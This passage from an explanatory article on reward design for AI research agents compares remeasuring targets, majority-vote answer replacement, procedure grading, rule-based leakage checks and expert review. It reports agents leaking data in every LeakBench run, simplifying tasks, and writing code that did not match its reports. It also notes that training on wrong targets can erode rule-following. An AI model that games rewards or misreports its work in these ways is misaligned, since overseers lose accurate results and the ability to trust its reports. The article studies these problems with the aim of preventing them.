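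Remeasuring the method is the only remedy in the table that fully separates the clean attempt from both others, but it takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues used a median of 170 million tokens per accepted environment, though nearly all the input was text that the system had already processed and stored. Only 2,117 of the 10,800 papers they screened met their criteria, which included having a method that fit the computing budget. Human experts were also less convinced than the AI judges that the environments were faithful to the papers, often because the agents had simplified the task to save computing time. A new measurement may therefore be correct only for the simplified task.

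Faults already in the data, such as the duplicate patients, can also affect a new measurement, so somebody has to examine the dataset and the split before measuring.

Yang and colleagues tested an easier way to replace wrong answers. Their program replaces the stored answer with the model's most common one if that answer has stayed the same over time and become steadily more frequent. With 50% reachable wrong answers, this raised the average mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9. The program would work in the skin disease example if most attempts were clean and agreed on 82%. In the LeakBench task without a stated prediction time, where four agents leaked in every run, it would have replaced a correct target with a leaky one.

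Grading the procedure lets a clean attempt earn a reward even if the published number is wrong. Used alone, it gives a badly built model the same reward as a good one, so it can't fully replace a numerical target. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 96 code repositories produced by research agents, shows why it is still worth adding. Rerunning the code gave the reported result in 33 repositories, but eight of those had other problems, such as code that didn't do what the report described. A reward for matching alone would have accepted all eight. Seven of the 96 had data or label leakage.

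Their auditing system caught seven of those eight cases by reading the code. Its published accuracy and recall imply that, across all 96 repositories, it found 23 of the 28 with problems but also flagged 16 of the 68 without any. A developer who used it to decide rewards would penalise about one in four sound attempts.

A check based on fixed rules can be more reliable if the rules are simple. Bao and colleagues labelled every column with the time it becomes available, and their program traced each of the agent's features back to those columns. It made no errors in 90 test cases, even when they had renamed the leaking columns. But the program relies on what the agent declares about its features. It also doesn't cover leaks from the agent's preprocessing code, so it would miss the rotated photographs in the skin disease example.

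Expert review can catch more kinds of fault, but it is too slow for training. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had researchers grade agents' attempts to answer the research questions of the researchers' own unpublished papers. The reviews found poor choices of data and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, which a comparison of numbers could have missed. But they took days, so the study covered only two papers, and reinforcement learning needs grades for thousands of attempts. Experts could instead check a sample of the targets and use what they find to improve the automatic checks.

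The remedies work better together. A developer can remeasure the target on checked data, keep the result hidden from the agent, and withhold the reward from attempts that break stated rules. An attempt that follows the rules can then match the target, so the rule check no longer has to make up for a wrong target. Wang and colleagues come close to this. Their agents don't see their scores on the hidden test data while they work, and a separate model gives zero reward to any submission that breaks the task's rules.

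Stating those rules takes almost no effort. In LeakBench, telling the two September agents when the prediction would be made was enough to stop the leaks in all 20 runs. But neither agent had trained on a reward that contradicted the instruction. If the target were wrong, an attempt that ignored the rule could still earn the reward, and training would gradually weaken the agent's tendency to follow the rule.
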